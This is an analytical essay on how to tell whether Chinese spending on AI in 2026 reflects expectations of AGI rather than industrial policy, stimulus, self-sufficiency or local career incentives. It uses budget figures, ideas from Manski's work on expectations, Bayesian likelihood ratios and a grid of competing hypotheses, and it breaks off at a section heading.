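# Telling AGI expectations from industrial policy and stimulus in Chinese AI spending

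## Who spends on AI in China, and through which channels

Chinese governments, state-owned companies and private technology firms spend several hundred billion yuan a year on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. (One US dollar bought about 6.7 yuan in October 2026.) Analysts disagree about how far this spending reflects a belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* uses nearly the same definition. Some analysts read the spending as a bid for AGI, while others think it has little to do with AGI.

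AI spending reflects AGI expectations only if a named decision-maker thinks that AGI will probably arrive within a stated period and will matter enough to change spending now. Other motives could also lead a province to build many data centres. Industrial policy is state support for chosen industries, whatever anyone believes about AGI. Stimulus is public or state-directed investment that aims to raise demand and growth in the short run. Self-sufficiency is the aim of making critical technology, above all AI chips, without foreign suppliers. Local officials may also want a large, visible project because it helps them win promotion, and private firms want to make money.

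Motives belong to people who control budgets, and in China a lot of different people do.

### Who sits where, and what a Five-Year Plan binds

The Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, sets the broad direction. The State Council, the cabinet under the premier, turns that direction into policy through its ministries and commissions. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the top economic planning agency, is the most important of these for AI investment. It drafts plans and selects many of the projects that receive central investment money. The Ministry of Finance raises and distributes the money. Below the central government, provinces and cities have their own budgets, land and investment companies.

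The central agencies compete with one another. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy, the science ministry led after the State Council published a national AI plan in 2017, the internet regulator overtook it from 2020, and the NDRC gained ground after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when the economy was weak. An agency whose main job is economic growth, such as the NDRC, will tend to talk about AI in terms of growth, whatever its staff privately think about AGI. These differences between agencies are one reason it can be misleading to treat "Beijing" as a single actor.

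The Six Networks, a 2026 infrastructure programme that includes computing power, passed through this chain in a few months. The Politburo called for stronger planning and construction of the networks on 28 April, according to Pogled.info's *„Шестте мрежи“ осигуряват солидна опора за висококачествено икономическо развитие*, a Bulgarian article close to the line of Chinese state media. The NDRC gave five-year figures for the work at a press conference on 31 July, where its spokesman said that companies would supply most of the money for computing.

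The Five-Year Plan, China's main planning document, works in a similar way. The fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030. Since the eleventh plan, which began in 2006, planners have labelled the main numerical targets either binding or anticipatory. Governments must meet the binding targets, which have mostly concerned energy, pollution, farmland and public services. Anticipatory targets describe results that planners expect companies and markets to deliver with the state's help. Officials, banks and state firms take a mention of an industry in the plan as strong encouragement, but the plan appropriates no money. The legislature, the National People's Congress, appropriates money once a year. In March 2026 it approved the budget report and a separate economic plan for the year (Xinhua, *China releases reports on budgets, national economic and social development plans*, 2026).

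The largest figure in circulation is a forecast of investment by parties other than the NDRC. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reported that the NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks over the plan period. The Chinese wording in 每日经济新闻's *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026) is weaker. It attributes the calculation to unnamed "relevant institutions" and describes the NDRC's own role as guiding planning and securing resources.

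### The central budget and special treasury bonds

The central government's science and technology budget for 2026 is 426.42 billion yuan, up 10 percent and equal to about 9.4 percent of central spending, according to People's Daily Online's *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* (2026). The budget covers every field of science, and the article breaks it down by basic and applied research but gives no figure for AI. In March, finance minister Lan Fo'an put fiscal funds for science and technology at nearly 1.3 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's fiscal expenditure to reach record high in 2026* (2026). The larger figure presumably includes local governments, and it also covers all of science.

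The other central source is ultra-long special treasury bonds, which the finance ministry sells to pay for national priorities. The 2026 issue, which the ministry finished selling in October, also came to 1.3 trillion yuan, by coincidence. Xinhua's *China raises 1.3 trillion yuan via ultra-long special treasury bonds issuance* (2026) gives the split: 800 billion for major national strategies and security projects, 250 billion for consumer trade-ins, 200 billion for equipment upgrades and 50 billion for a fund to boost domestic demand. Any AI money is within the 800 billion and the 200 billion. In April the NDRC released a list of 336 projects that would share 216.8 billion yuan of bond money. *China emite títulos especiais ultralongos para fomentar grandes projetos incluindo IA* (2026), which relays Xinhua, names AI as one field on that list, along with underground pipes, farmland, transport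 along the Yangtze and universities. An analyst can't work out AI's share of the central budget from these figures.

Decision-making here is highly centralised. The State Council proposes the total, the legislature approves it, and the NDRC picks projects. The national treasury bears the financial risk because it must repay bondholders whether or not a project works. Responsibility for losses is less clear. The National Audit Office checks the spending and reports to the legislature's Standing Committee. In its June 2026 report on the previous year's budget, it found that some recipients had misused long-term bond money, according to GMT8 Press' *2025 annual audit report released* (2026). That finding concerns diverted funds and poor execution. Auditors have a harder time dealing with an honest official who backs a useless computing centre.

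### Guidance funds

A government guidance fund invests state capital to draw other investors into priority industries. The main one for AI is the national AI industry investment fund, which RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) put at $8.2 billion. In 2026 the finance ministry's half-year report listed it among several funds that steer outside capital towards AI and new materials, with more support for fields where foreign suppliers could cut China off. 刘's (2026) account of that report, *加紧培育壮大新动能 中央本级科技支出预算增长10%*, does not give the fund's size, so RAND's figure is still the one to use.

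Government sponsors set a fund's purpose and limits, and its managers choose the companies. Losses fall first on the public bodies that put in capital and on their co-investors, many of which are state firms or banks. Because so many parties share each investment, no single official is clearly responsible for a bad one.

### The state telecom operators

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom run the country's phone networks and a growing part of its data centres. A commission under the State Council holds the state's majority stake in them, and the Party controls who runs them. All three also have minority shareholders in Hong Kong and Shanghai. Their managers decide what to build, within the limits signalled in the plan and by the state owner.

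For 2026 the three operators told investors to expect capital expenditure (capex, or spending on buildings and equipment) of 136.6 billion, 73 billion and about 50 billion yuan, according to etnet's *中移動去年少賺1%遜預期，惟派息反增獲大行唱好* (2026). The total is roughly 260 billion yuan, and each operator's figure is lower than in 2025. A growing share of capex goes to computing. China Telecom planned to spend 25.5 billion yuan on computing, up 26 percent, according to 星岛头条's *中电信去年纯利升0.5% 料今年资本开支将按年下降9.2%* (2026). China Unicom planned to spend over 35 percent of its capex on computing. The bank Citi estimated that AI would account for about 37 percent of the operators' 2026 capex, according to 东方财富网's *花旗：维持三大中资电讯股“买入”评级 明年算力基建建设料重回焦点* (2026). Applied to the operators' planned total, that share is about 96 billion yuan.

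In 2026 the operators were moving money from phone masts to servers and spending less overall. China Mobile cut its planned capex by 9.5 percent and had just paid out 75 percent of its 2025 profit as dividends, which doesn't look like the behaviour of a company rushing to build AGI. The shift also has an obvious commercial reason. An analyst at the research firm Omdia said in RCR Wireless' *China Unicom cuts capex, boosts AI infra spending* (2026) that revenue from ordinary phone customers has slowed, while cloud and AI services are growing. China Telecom's chairman likewise called AI data centres a main source of future revenue and profit.

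This may change. In November China Mobile said it would spend more than 100 billion yuan on computing in 2027 (EconoTimes, *China Mobile Plans 2027 Computing Outlay Above 100 Billion Yuan*, 2026). Citi expects AI to account for about 60 percent of the operators' capex that year.

If the data centres lose money, minority shareholders lose through dividends and the share price, and the state loses as owner. The effect on the state is already visible for state firms in general. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Finance* reported that central government income from its companies was due to fall 4.8 percent in 2026, to 371.6 billion yuan, mainly because some of them had earned less in 2025. The operators' heads answer to the Party and the state owner, who may forgive a weak return on a project they asked for.

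### Provinces, cities and computing vouchers

Local governments do most of China's public spending. From January to July 2026 they spent 13.8 trillion of the 16.3 trillion yuan spent through the general public budget, or about 85 percent (刘, 2026, *同比增长1.5%！前七个月我国科学技术支出5408亿元*). A good part of that money came from the central government, whose transfers to local governments were due to reach 10.42 trillion yuan for the year. But provincial and city leaders decide whether to offer an AI company cheap land, a subsidy or an equity investment from a local fund.

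Computing vouchers are the local tool most specific to AI. A city pays part of the bill when a small company rents computing power. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* reports that Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for vouchers that cover up to 80 percent of the rental fee, while Chengdu pledged 100 million and Shandong province 30 million. The article gives no year for these budgets, so they indicate scale and are not 2026 figures. Cities announce these schemes separately, so finding a total means adding them up by hand. Even Shanghai's budget is small, at under one percent of what Tencent invested in a single quarter of 2026.

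The same article reports that some Chinese data centres have run at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Vouchers that subsidise renting computing power therefore also bring customers to underused data centres. When a project fails, the local government bears the loss, and a higher level of government may have to step in if the city is already deep in debt. The official who launched the project has often moved to another post by then.

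### Private companies

The largest sums traceable to AI are private. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, spent 81.4 billion yuan on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, spent 50.5 billion, up 60 percent from a year earlier. Both spent more cash than they took in, Tencent by 69 billion yuan and Alibaba by 34.5 billion, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars, Anxieties about Profit Payback* (2026). Forecasts have quickly become outdated. In May, the market expected Tencent to spend 90 to 100 billion yuan in the whole year, according to 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元* (2026).

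ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, probably spends more than either, but it isn't publicly listed, so outsiders depend on leaked figures, which differ by more than a factor of two. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*, relaying the South China Morning Post, gives a 2026 plan of just over 200 billion yuan, up from 160 billion. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026), whose title is in Singapore dollars, cites Bloomberg's sources for a figure of as much as US$70 billion, with one source giving a range of 400 to 500 billion yuan. The sources also said that the company revises the figure at least every quarter, so the two reports may both have been accurate when the figures were leaked.

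Founders, boards and senior managers make these decisions, and the money belongs to shareholders and lenders. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reported that the company's net profit for the first half of 2026 fell to $20 billion as its AI spending rose. In September, banks were lining up a $29.6 billion loan for ByteDance, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). Alibaba sold $10 billion of new shares in August to pay for computing, and by November its share price had fallen about 40 percent over the year, as The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reported. Its finance chief told investors that the company would judge AI spending by its return and aim for positive cash flow again, according to 聯合新聞網's *阿里Q3賺翻淨利躍增2.1倍…擴大AI建設 自由現金淨流出擴大* (2026).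 Managers talk this way when shareholders can punish them, a pressure that city governments don't face.

The state still influences private spending. The Decoder reports that ByteDance is buying more Chinese chips partly to satisfy Beijing's push for domestic suppliers. So a private firm's choice of chips may reflect state policy even when the size of its budget doesn't.

American spending is several times larger than Chinese spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. The highest figure for ByteDance is about a tenth of that, though data centres cost less to build in China.

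### Pledged, committed and spent

News reports treat pledged, committed and spent money as if they were the same. Pledged money is an announced intention. Committed money is backed by some obligation, such as an approved budget, capital that investors have signed up to provide, or a loan agreement. Spent money has already been paid out.

Alibaba has pledged to put at least 380 billion yuan into AI and cloud over three years, according to CIW's *Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu Q4 earnings reveal what AI ambition costs* (2026). It spent 126 billion yuan on capex in the fiscal year to March 2026, which is about a third of the pledge if all of it counts. Alibaba's chief executive has said the pledge might turn out to be too low. The bond issue of 1.3 trillion yuan is committed money. The treasury has raised the cash and assigned it to purposes, but a project on the NDRC's list may take years to use its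 share.

What counts as AI spending also changes between stages. CIW reports that Tencent spent 18 billion yuan "on AI" in 2025, while its capex that year was 79.2 billion. A company can raise or lower its "AI spending" by tens of billions of yuan by changing what it counts, even if it buys the same number of servers.

Public budgets can also differ widely from actual spending. In the March announcement, the government promised 7.1 percent growth in fiscal funds for science and technology. Over the first seven months of 2026, governments at all levels spent 540.8 billion yuan on science and technology, up only 1.5 percent. The two figures may not cover quite the same accounts, and ministries may spend faster late in the year, so the difference doesn't prove a shortfall, but it is a reason not to treat a budget headline as evidence of urgency.

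Of the three, money already spent is the best evidence of what people believe. A pledge is easy to make and can please a superior or investors without reflecting much belief.

### How one yuan becomes three

Adding up announcements counts the same money more than once, because it passes through several organizations and each one announces it.

In a hypothetical example, the central government pledges 2 billion yuan for AI computing and pays it into a guidance fund. A province and some state firms add 3 billion, and the fund announces 5 billion yuan of committed capital. The fund then puts 4 billion into a data centre in one city, including all of the central money. A bank lends another 6 billion, and the city announces a project worth 10 billion. The three announcements add up to 17 billion yuan, but they count the central government's 2 billion three times. The actual total is 11 billion,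 made up of the fund's 5 billion and the bank's loan. If the builder has paid its suppliers 3 billion so far, only 3 billion has been spent on AI. If a telecom operator builds the centre and reports part of the cost in its own capex, some of the money may be counted a fourth time.

Official investment totals can include both state funding and the other investment it is expected to attract. In April, according to Xinhua's *China announces fresh funding for equipment upgrades* (2026), the NDRC assigned 91.5 billion yuan of bond money to equipment upgrades and said that it would drive total investment of more than 380 billion yuan, a figure that includes the bond money.

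A draft plan for a national network of data centres has the same problem on a far larger scale. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров*, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were discussing spending about 2 trillion yuan over five years. The money would come mainly from government debt, including special treasury bonds, and from state funds, with some bank loans and private capital. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres. Adding the 2 trillion yuan to the bond issue, the funds' capital and the operators' capex would therefore count a good deal of money twice. The plan's total also isn't directly comparable with the NDRC's 4 trillion, because it excludes spending by Alibaba and Tencent, while the NDRC's figure comes mainly from company investment and may well include it.

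To avoid double counting, spending can be counted only when someone pays for a chip, a building or a salary, with the source of the payer's money recorded separately. This works well for listed companies but badly for projects that belong to city investment companies, whose accounts are late and hard to read, so any national total will be partly uncertain.

### Why the split has to come first

A careful total for 2026 would still show a boom, but an uneven one. Tencent spent more in one quarter than in the whole previous year, while the state operators planned lower capex and public science spending barely grew. Much of the visible surge came from companies that answer to shareholders, so it is evidence about those companies rather than about what China's leaders believe.

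Brookings notes that Chinese companies talk less about AGI than American ones, and names Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as one of the exceptions. Even if Wu's belief in AGI explained all of Alibaba's spending, it wouldn't show what the Politburo believes, because the Politburo neither approved the sum nor provided the money. RAND reads policy discussion in Beijing as centring on economic and industrial uses of AI. Founders may persuade leaders, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that the Party has invited AI pioneers to high-level meetings, but evidence of that influence would have to come from what the leaders did afterwards, not from Alibaba's capital spending. Beijing's willingness to allow the spending is also weak evidence that its leaders expect AGI, since a government with any of the other motives, such as industrial policy or stimulus, would allow it too.

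City projects are also weak evidence of whether China's leaders expect AGI. After the 2017 national plan, provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies and competed to become national hubs, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A mayor who builds a computing centre may be responding to a signal from Beijing without knowing or caring about the reasons for it, and the centre would look the same whether the Politburo expected AGI by 2030 or had never discussed it.

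Central government money is therefore the best evidence of what central leaders believe, but it is also the channel with the poorest figures on AI. The best figures come from listed companies, whose spending is the weakest evidence of the Politburo's views.

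## What each motive predicts, and why the total cannot decide

Even perfect figures on China's central spending on AI would not by themselves show why its leaders spend the money. This is an identification problem, in which several different causes would produce the same observed behaviour.

The economist Charles Manski described a general version of the problem in *Measuring Expectations* (2004). People who choose under uncertainty act on both what they want and what they expect, and Manski argued that we can't separate the two from their choices alone. One of his examples is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers another player part of a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both keep their shares, and if not, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski worked out what six types of proposer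 would do. Three care only about their own money, and three care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group, the types differ in which offers they expect the other player to accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, including two that care only about their own money.

Suppose a selfish proposer has 100 dollars to divide. He thinks an offer of 30 has a 43 percent chance of being accepted and an offer of 50 is sure to be accepted. Offering 30 would earn him about 30 dollars on average (43 percent of the remaining 70), while offering 50 would earn him 50, so he splits the money evenly out of self-interest.

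Economists usually get around this by assuming that people's expectations are correct, so they only have to infer preferences. Manski finds the assumption implausible in many cases, since ordinary decision-makers have as much trouble learning the truth as economists do. Analysts of China can make the same assumption without noticing. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 may assume the Politburo does too, and read modest spending as a lack of ambition. The leaders might be ambitious but expect AGI much later.

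Manski's solution is to ask people what probabilities they assign to events. That works for job loss or future income, but researchers cannot survey the Politburo.

People therefore argue about the same facts without resolving their disagreement. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an essay from early 2025, stages a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. In January 2025 the Bank of China, a state bank, launched a five-year, 1 trillion yuan programme to support AI. The Believer calls this commitment, and the Skeptic replies that the money also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. They also disagree about the $47 billion third round of the national chip fund, which the Skeptic thinks ordinary economic or military concerns could justify. The essay sides with the Skeptic, largely because it finds no centralised AGI project and no clear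 sign that senior policymakers expect AGI soon.

### Two officials with the same budget

A simple model shows how much a total can hide. An official keeps adding to an AI budget while another yuan brings more than a yuan's worth of benefit, and stops where the value of the last yuan equals its cost:

1 = pV + r

Here p is the chance of AGI as the official sees it, V is the value of the last yuan spent if AGI comes, and r is the value of that yuan for all other motives, such as growth, a promotion or independence from American chips.

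Suppose two officials, a hedger and a builder, are each setting an AI budget. The hedger gives AGI a 10 percent chance (p = 0.1) and thinks the last yuan she spends would be worth five if AGI came (V = 5). The possibility of AGI therefore adds 0.5 to the value of that yuan, and she stops where her other motives add the other 0.5 (r = 0.5). The builder gives AGI no chance (p = 0), so he stops where his other motives alone make the last yuan worth one (r = 1). If those motives are strong enough, both officials stop at the same budget, say 100 billion yuan.

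A change in beliefs about AGI would affect the two budgets differently. Suppose officials fund the best projects first, so that r falls by 0.01 with every extra billion yuan. The hedger's r starts at 1.5 and reaches 0.5 at 100 billion, while the builder's starts at 2 and reaches 1. If both became convinced that AGI is impossible, the hedger would cut her budget to 50 billion, where r alone equals 1, and the builder would change nothing. The possibility of AGI therefore explained half of her budget and none of his, although both had budgeted 100 billion.

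Even an analyst who knew that AGI added 0.5 to the value of the last yuan couldn't work out p. A 10 percent chance of something worth 5 gives 0.5, and so does a 1 percent chance of something worth 50, or a 50 percent chance of something worth 1. This matters because AGI expectations, as defined at the start, require a belief that AGI is likely. The hedger thinks AGI will probably not happen and spends in case it does, but her spending looks just like that of an official who thinks AGI is likely but less valuable than she does.

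### Present, sufficient, or decisive for the amount

"Is China spending on AI because of AGI?" combines three questions, and the hedger answers each of them differently.

The AGI motive was present for her, since it added to the value of each yuan. It wasn't sufficient to justify the budget alone, because a yuan that returns only 0.5 isn't worth spending, and with no other motive she would have spent nothing. It still raised her spending by 50 billion yuan, so a motive that couldn't support a single project alone can account for half the money.

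A motive can also be present without affecting spending. If the hedger can only find 50 billion yuan worth of chips to buy, she spends 50 billion whether or not she thinks about AGI. This case is realistic, as Chan (2026) testified to a US House committee that export controls and limited capital keep Chinese AI labs short of computing power. If a budget doesn't rise after an AI breakthrough, the reason may therefore be a shortage of chips rather than a lack of belief in AGI.

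Analysts disagree largely about whether AGI is among Beijing's motives at all. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers aren't trying to achieve AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology that will boost many sectors. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues from the policy record that AGI was an explicit policy goal by 2025, though this reading depends partly on how one translates the Chinese term. Even if Jamestown is right, it doesn't follow that Beijing spends more than it would have for ordinary reasons. A stated goal is evidence that the motive exists, but showing how much spending it adds takes a different kind of evidence.

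### Why a large total barely moves the odds

Evidence can distinguish between two explanations if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick described how CIA analysts tried using it. They started from prior odds P, judged the likelihood ratio L of each new piece of evidence, and multiplied the two to get the revised odds, R = P × L. If an analyst thinks foreign troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it isn't, L is 2, and such a move doubles the odds of war.

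Chinese AI spending can have several motives at once, and hardly anyone doubts that ordinary motives are at work. The useful hypotheses to compare are therefore that ordinary motives alone drive the spending, and that ordinary motives and AGI expectations drive it together.

Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 percent chance, that China's central leaders expect AGI. She thinks spending as large as 2026's was 90 percent likely if they do and 80 percent likely if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which raises her estimate from 20 percent to about 22 percent. These numbers are invented, but the argument doesn't depend much on them. For the total to shift her estimate a lot, she would have to argue that ordinary motives probably wouldn't have produced it. That is hard to argue about a government that has spent heavily on electric cars, solar panels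 and high-speed rail.

Zlotnick also explains how evidence that sounds dramatic can have a ratio near 1. A large country might threaten a small neighbour for months, then move troops to the border. "No invasion" originally included both leaving the neighbour alone and applying heavy pressure short of war, but the threats have already ruled out the first. A country applying heavy pressure is almost as likely to move troops as one planning to invade, so the troop movements barely change the odds of invasion.

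The hypothesis that China's leaders don't expect AGI once included the possibility that they didn't care much about AI, and a large spending total would have been good evidence against that. But indifference hasn't been a serious explanation since the national AI plan of 2017. The remaining possibility is that they care a great deal about AI for reasons other than AGI, which also predicts a large total.

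The gap between American and Chinese AI spending is some evidence that China has no AGI fever, as the Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate argues. But it doesn't settle the question, because shortages of chips and capital would produce a gap even if Chinese leaders and founders believed in AGI wholeheartedly.

Sometimes a hypothesis is too broad for spending data to test. Jamestown argues that Beijing treats frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy as mutually reinforcing parts of one strategy. That may be true, but if spending on frontier models and spending on factory software both count as support for the AGI reading, neither can test it. Chan's position has a similar problem if every large training cluster counts as general-purpose industrial infrastructure.

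### The predictions side by side

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles written for use inside the CIA, recommends comparing explanations in a grid, with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the analyst works along each row and judges how well one item fits every hypothesis, instead of collecting support for a favourite. An item that fits them all is of little use. Heuer compares it to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. He also recommends that analysts write down what they should be seeing under each hypothesis but aren't.

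The table below applies this to the five motives behind public spending. Its entries are inferences from what a sensible official with each motive would want, not findings about what Chinese officials have done.

| | AGI expectations | Industrial policy | Local career incentives | Stimulus | Self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Jumps after signs that AGI is closer; most spending comes before the expected date | Follows planning cycles and lasts for years | Comes early enough in a leader's term to show results | Rises when growth weakens and eases when it recovers | Jumps after new export controls |
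| **Place** | Wherever power, chips and researchers allow the largest projects | Existing industrial clusters and national hubs | Almost every city, since each has leaders who want promotion | Places with weak demand and idle builders | Near chipmakers and their suppliers |
| **Concentration** | A few very large sites or teams | Many firms along the supply chain | Many small projects that duplicate one another | Wide spread, favouring projects that can start at once | Heavy on chips and chipmaking tools, lighter on data centres |
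| **Choice of chips** | The best available, foreign or not | Domestic, if the penalty is modest | Whatever superiors currently praise | Whatever arrives soonest | Domestic, even when slower and dearer |
| **Financing** | Money with few conditions on return | Guidance funds, tax breaks, cheap loans | Land and debt that falls due after the leader leaves | Special bonds and bank loans with spending deadlines | Chip funds and guaranteed orders |
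| **Tolerance of loss** | Very high for frontier research | Moderate while the industry grows | High if losses surface late | High, since construction itself raises demand | High for domestic suppliers |
| **Secrecy** | High for training runs and their results | Low | Very low, since superiors must notice | Low, since publicity raises confidence | High for chipmaking methods |
| **What the spender gives up** | Growth, jobs, rival technologies or chip independence | Support for other industries | Services that superiors don't measure | Room to borrow later | Speed, quality and money |

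Private companies need one more column, for profit. If profit is the motive, spending should follow customer demand and share prices, companies should buy the cheapest adequate chips, and managers should cut back when investors lose patience. The AGI column applies to companies too, since a founder who expects AGI within a few years should be willing to lose money for longer than demand alone would justify.

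Real programmes will match several columns. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) lists AI, economic resilience, manufacturing and environmental goals among the aims of the Six Networks programme. An official who needs several ministries to approve a project has good reason to give it several purposes, so it is hard to tell from a list of stated aims which of them secured the funding.

Some rows are also weaker than they look. Concentration of chips is probably the most popular test of belief in AGI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic says that anyone who truly believed in AGI would be pulling China's scattered chips into large central clusters. He cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000. The Believer answers that American export controls explain the small clusters. The Skeptic's argument is stronger for 2024, although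 a million chips of varying quality that belong to many different owners are not easy to combine.

A deeper problem with the concentration row is that it depends on the assumption that the way to AGI is to train ever larger models on ever more chips, as the leading American labs do. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) finds that many in China see embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines, as an important route to AGI. Their earlier study, *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), says that China's top state-funded AI institutes are exploring alternatives to large models. Officials who hold such views could expect AGI and still spread their money over dozens of robotics projects. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* adds that Chinese labs may do work that Silicon Valley would recognise as a step to AGI without calling it that.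 So the absence of a giant cluster is stronger evidence against belief in the large-model route than against AGI expectations in general.

An analyst can infer a motive from the choice of chips only when the buyer has alternatives. Under the draft plan for a national data-centre network, at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips, would come from local suppliers, according to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. An official seeking self-sufficiency would want this, but so would one who expected AGI in five years and expected Washington to cut off foreign chips in two. A refusal to buy better foreign chips that were reliably available would be much stronger evidence that self-sufficiency took priority.

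The row on what the spender gives up is the most informative, because the AGI column conflicts with the others there. A local leader seeking promotion won't sacrifice visible growth for a secret training run, and a planner who wants stimulus won't hold back construction to save electricity for one. If central leaders made such sacrifices, they would be hard to explain by ordinary motives.

### Following events

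Spending at a single point in time fits too many explanations, so the tests in the following sections use changes in spending. One kind of test starts with an event that affects one motive more than the others and checks whether spending changes with that motive. For example, an investment slump should mostly strengthen the stimulus motive, and new export controls should strengthen the self-sufficiency motive. A new city leader brings new career incentives, and a striking model release should make AGI seem more likely.

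If a slump makes every yuan of construction worth 0.2 more, the hedger and the builder both raise their budgets from 100 to 120 billion yuan. An analyst who saw this could conclude that stimulus affects how much they spend, but not that AGI expectations are absent, because the hedger reacted exactly as the builder did. To tell the two apart, she needs an event that changes p. If the hedger sees a new model and raises her estimate of the chance of AGI to 20 percent, while the builder's estimate stays the same, the hedger's budget rises from 100 to 150 billion yuan and the builder's stays at 100 billion.

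But no real event changes only p. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made many people think AGI was closer, but it also showed that chatbots could attract huge numbers of users, which raised AI's ordinary commercial value. If the release adds 0.5 to the builder's r, he also spends 150 billion, and the test fails. The January 2025 release of R1, a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had similarly mixed effects. The Carnegie Endowment says DeepSeek's breakthrough sped up AI adoption in China but also raised questions about whether China's AI strategy made economic sense.

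The other events don't isolate a single motive either. An investment slump gives a city more reason to fund construction, but it also cuts tax revenue and land sales, so the city may have less to spend. The slump also makes any new growth industry more attractive, which adds an industrial-policy reason for the same projects. Changes of local leader aren't random. If Beijing sends an official with a technology background to a city that already has an AI industry, spending may rise after he arrives for reasons unrelated to his career prospects.

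The effect of export controls on spending is hard to isolate, even though they look like the most distinct of the four motives. Chan names two waves of controls that pushed Chinese policymakers to prioritise chip self-sufficiency: the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and against sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the Biden administration's controls of October 2022 and 2023. But the controls also limited how many chips anyone could buy for any purpose. They may have persuaded some Chinese leaders that Washington considered AI decisive, which is a reason to take AGI more seriously. The October 2022 controls also came less than two months before ChatGPT, so annual figures can't separate the effects of the two.

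Talk of a race can also change motives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of an AI race takes hold. A surge in Chinese spending after American speeches about a race might then show that the speeches created a motive rather than correctly described one. Zlotnick saw the same difficulty in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's public warnings against placing missiles in Cuba were meant to change Soviet policy, so an analyst couldn't treat them as evidence of it. In an event test, the evidence is the Chinese response, and the event itself isn't evidence of what Chinese leaders believed beforehand.

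Announcement dates can also mislead, because officials decide on spending long before they announce it. The Bank of China launched its trillion-yuan programme in the same month that DeepSeek released R1. R1 almost certainly didn't cause the programme, because a state bank doesn't prepare one of that size in a few days, but a chart of monthly announcements would suggest that it did. Old evidence is less useful, as Zlotnick warned, because governments change their minds. ChinaTalk's verdict for the Skeptic was reasonable in early 2025, but it can't establish what Chinese leaders expect in late 2026.

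### Comparing AI with other industries

The other kind of test compares AI with industries that have nothing to do with AGI. If local governments subsidise solar panels, duplicate one another's factories and tolerate years of losses, then ordinary motives are sufficient to explain the same behaviour in AI, even without expectations of AGI.

Comparing AI with other industries works best in combination with an event. Suppose that in the year after a slump, state support for AI rises by 30 percent and support for batteries by 25 percent. Whatever the two industries have in common, such as the need for growth, probably explains most of the rise in AI support. Only the remaining 5 percentage points need an explanation specific to AI, and AGI expectations are just one candidate. AI also has military and surveillance uses that solar panels lack, and it is a younger industry than solar or batteries,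 so it may grow faster because it started from less.

The best sector to compare with AI depends on the motive being tested. Solar panels and electric cars are good comparisons for industrial policy and career incentives. Aircraft engines are better for self-sufficiency, because China has long wanted to replace foreign suppliers there too. For stimulus, computing can be compared with water systems and underground pipes, which the Six Networks programme also funds. If spending on computing and pipes speeds up and slows down together, the two probably share a cause. Power grids are a poorer comparison because data centres need electricity, so an AI boom would also raise grid spending. An analyst who used grids would subtract part of the effect she wanted to measure.

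Robotics is a poor comparison for AI, even though Beijing promotes both in the same documents. If Hannas and colleagues are right that many in China see robots as a route to AGI, AGI expectations could be raising spending on both robotics and AI, and we could conclude nothing from a small difference between them. Chips have the same flaw because AI now drives much of the demand for the most advanced ones.

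After the Politburo used the Chinese term for AGI in 2023, the industry ministry made AGI a focus area in a funding round, according to ChinaTalk. The other areas included the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting. The AGI projects aimed for data centres with just 1,024 AI chips. The metaverse was not expected to match people at most cognitive work, so its inclusion alongside AGI suggests that the ministry was funding a set of fashionable future industries. This is decent evidence about one ministry in 2023, when the term was new to Chinese policy, but much weaker evidence about the Politburo three years later.

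## Checking for ordinary industrial policy: the guidance funds

Guidance funds are the best place to compare AI with other industries, because Chinese governments use them for almost everything they want to build. Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* lists electric vehicles, renewable energy and 5G among the technologies the funds helped develop before chips and AI. The funds could point to AGI expectations only if AI received a larger share of the money, longer terms, faster funding or more room to fail than other industries did.

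### From a city budget to a startup

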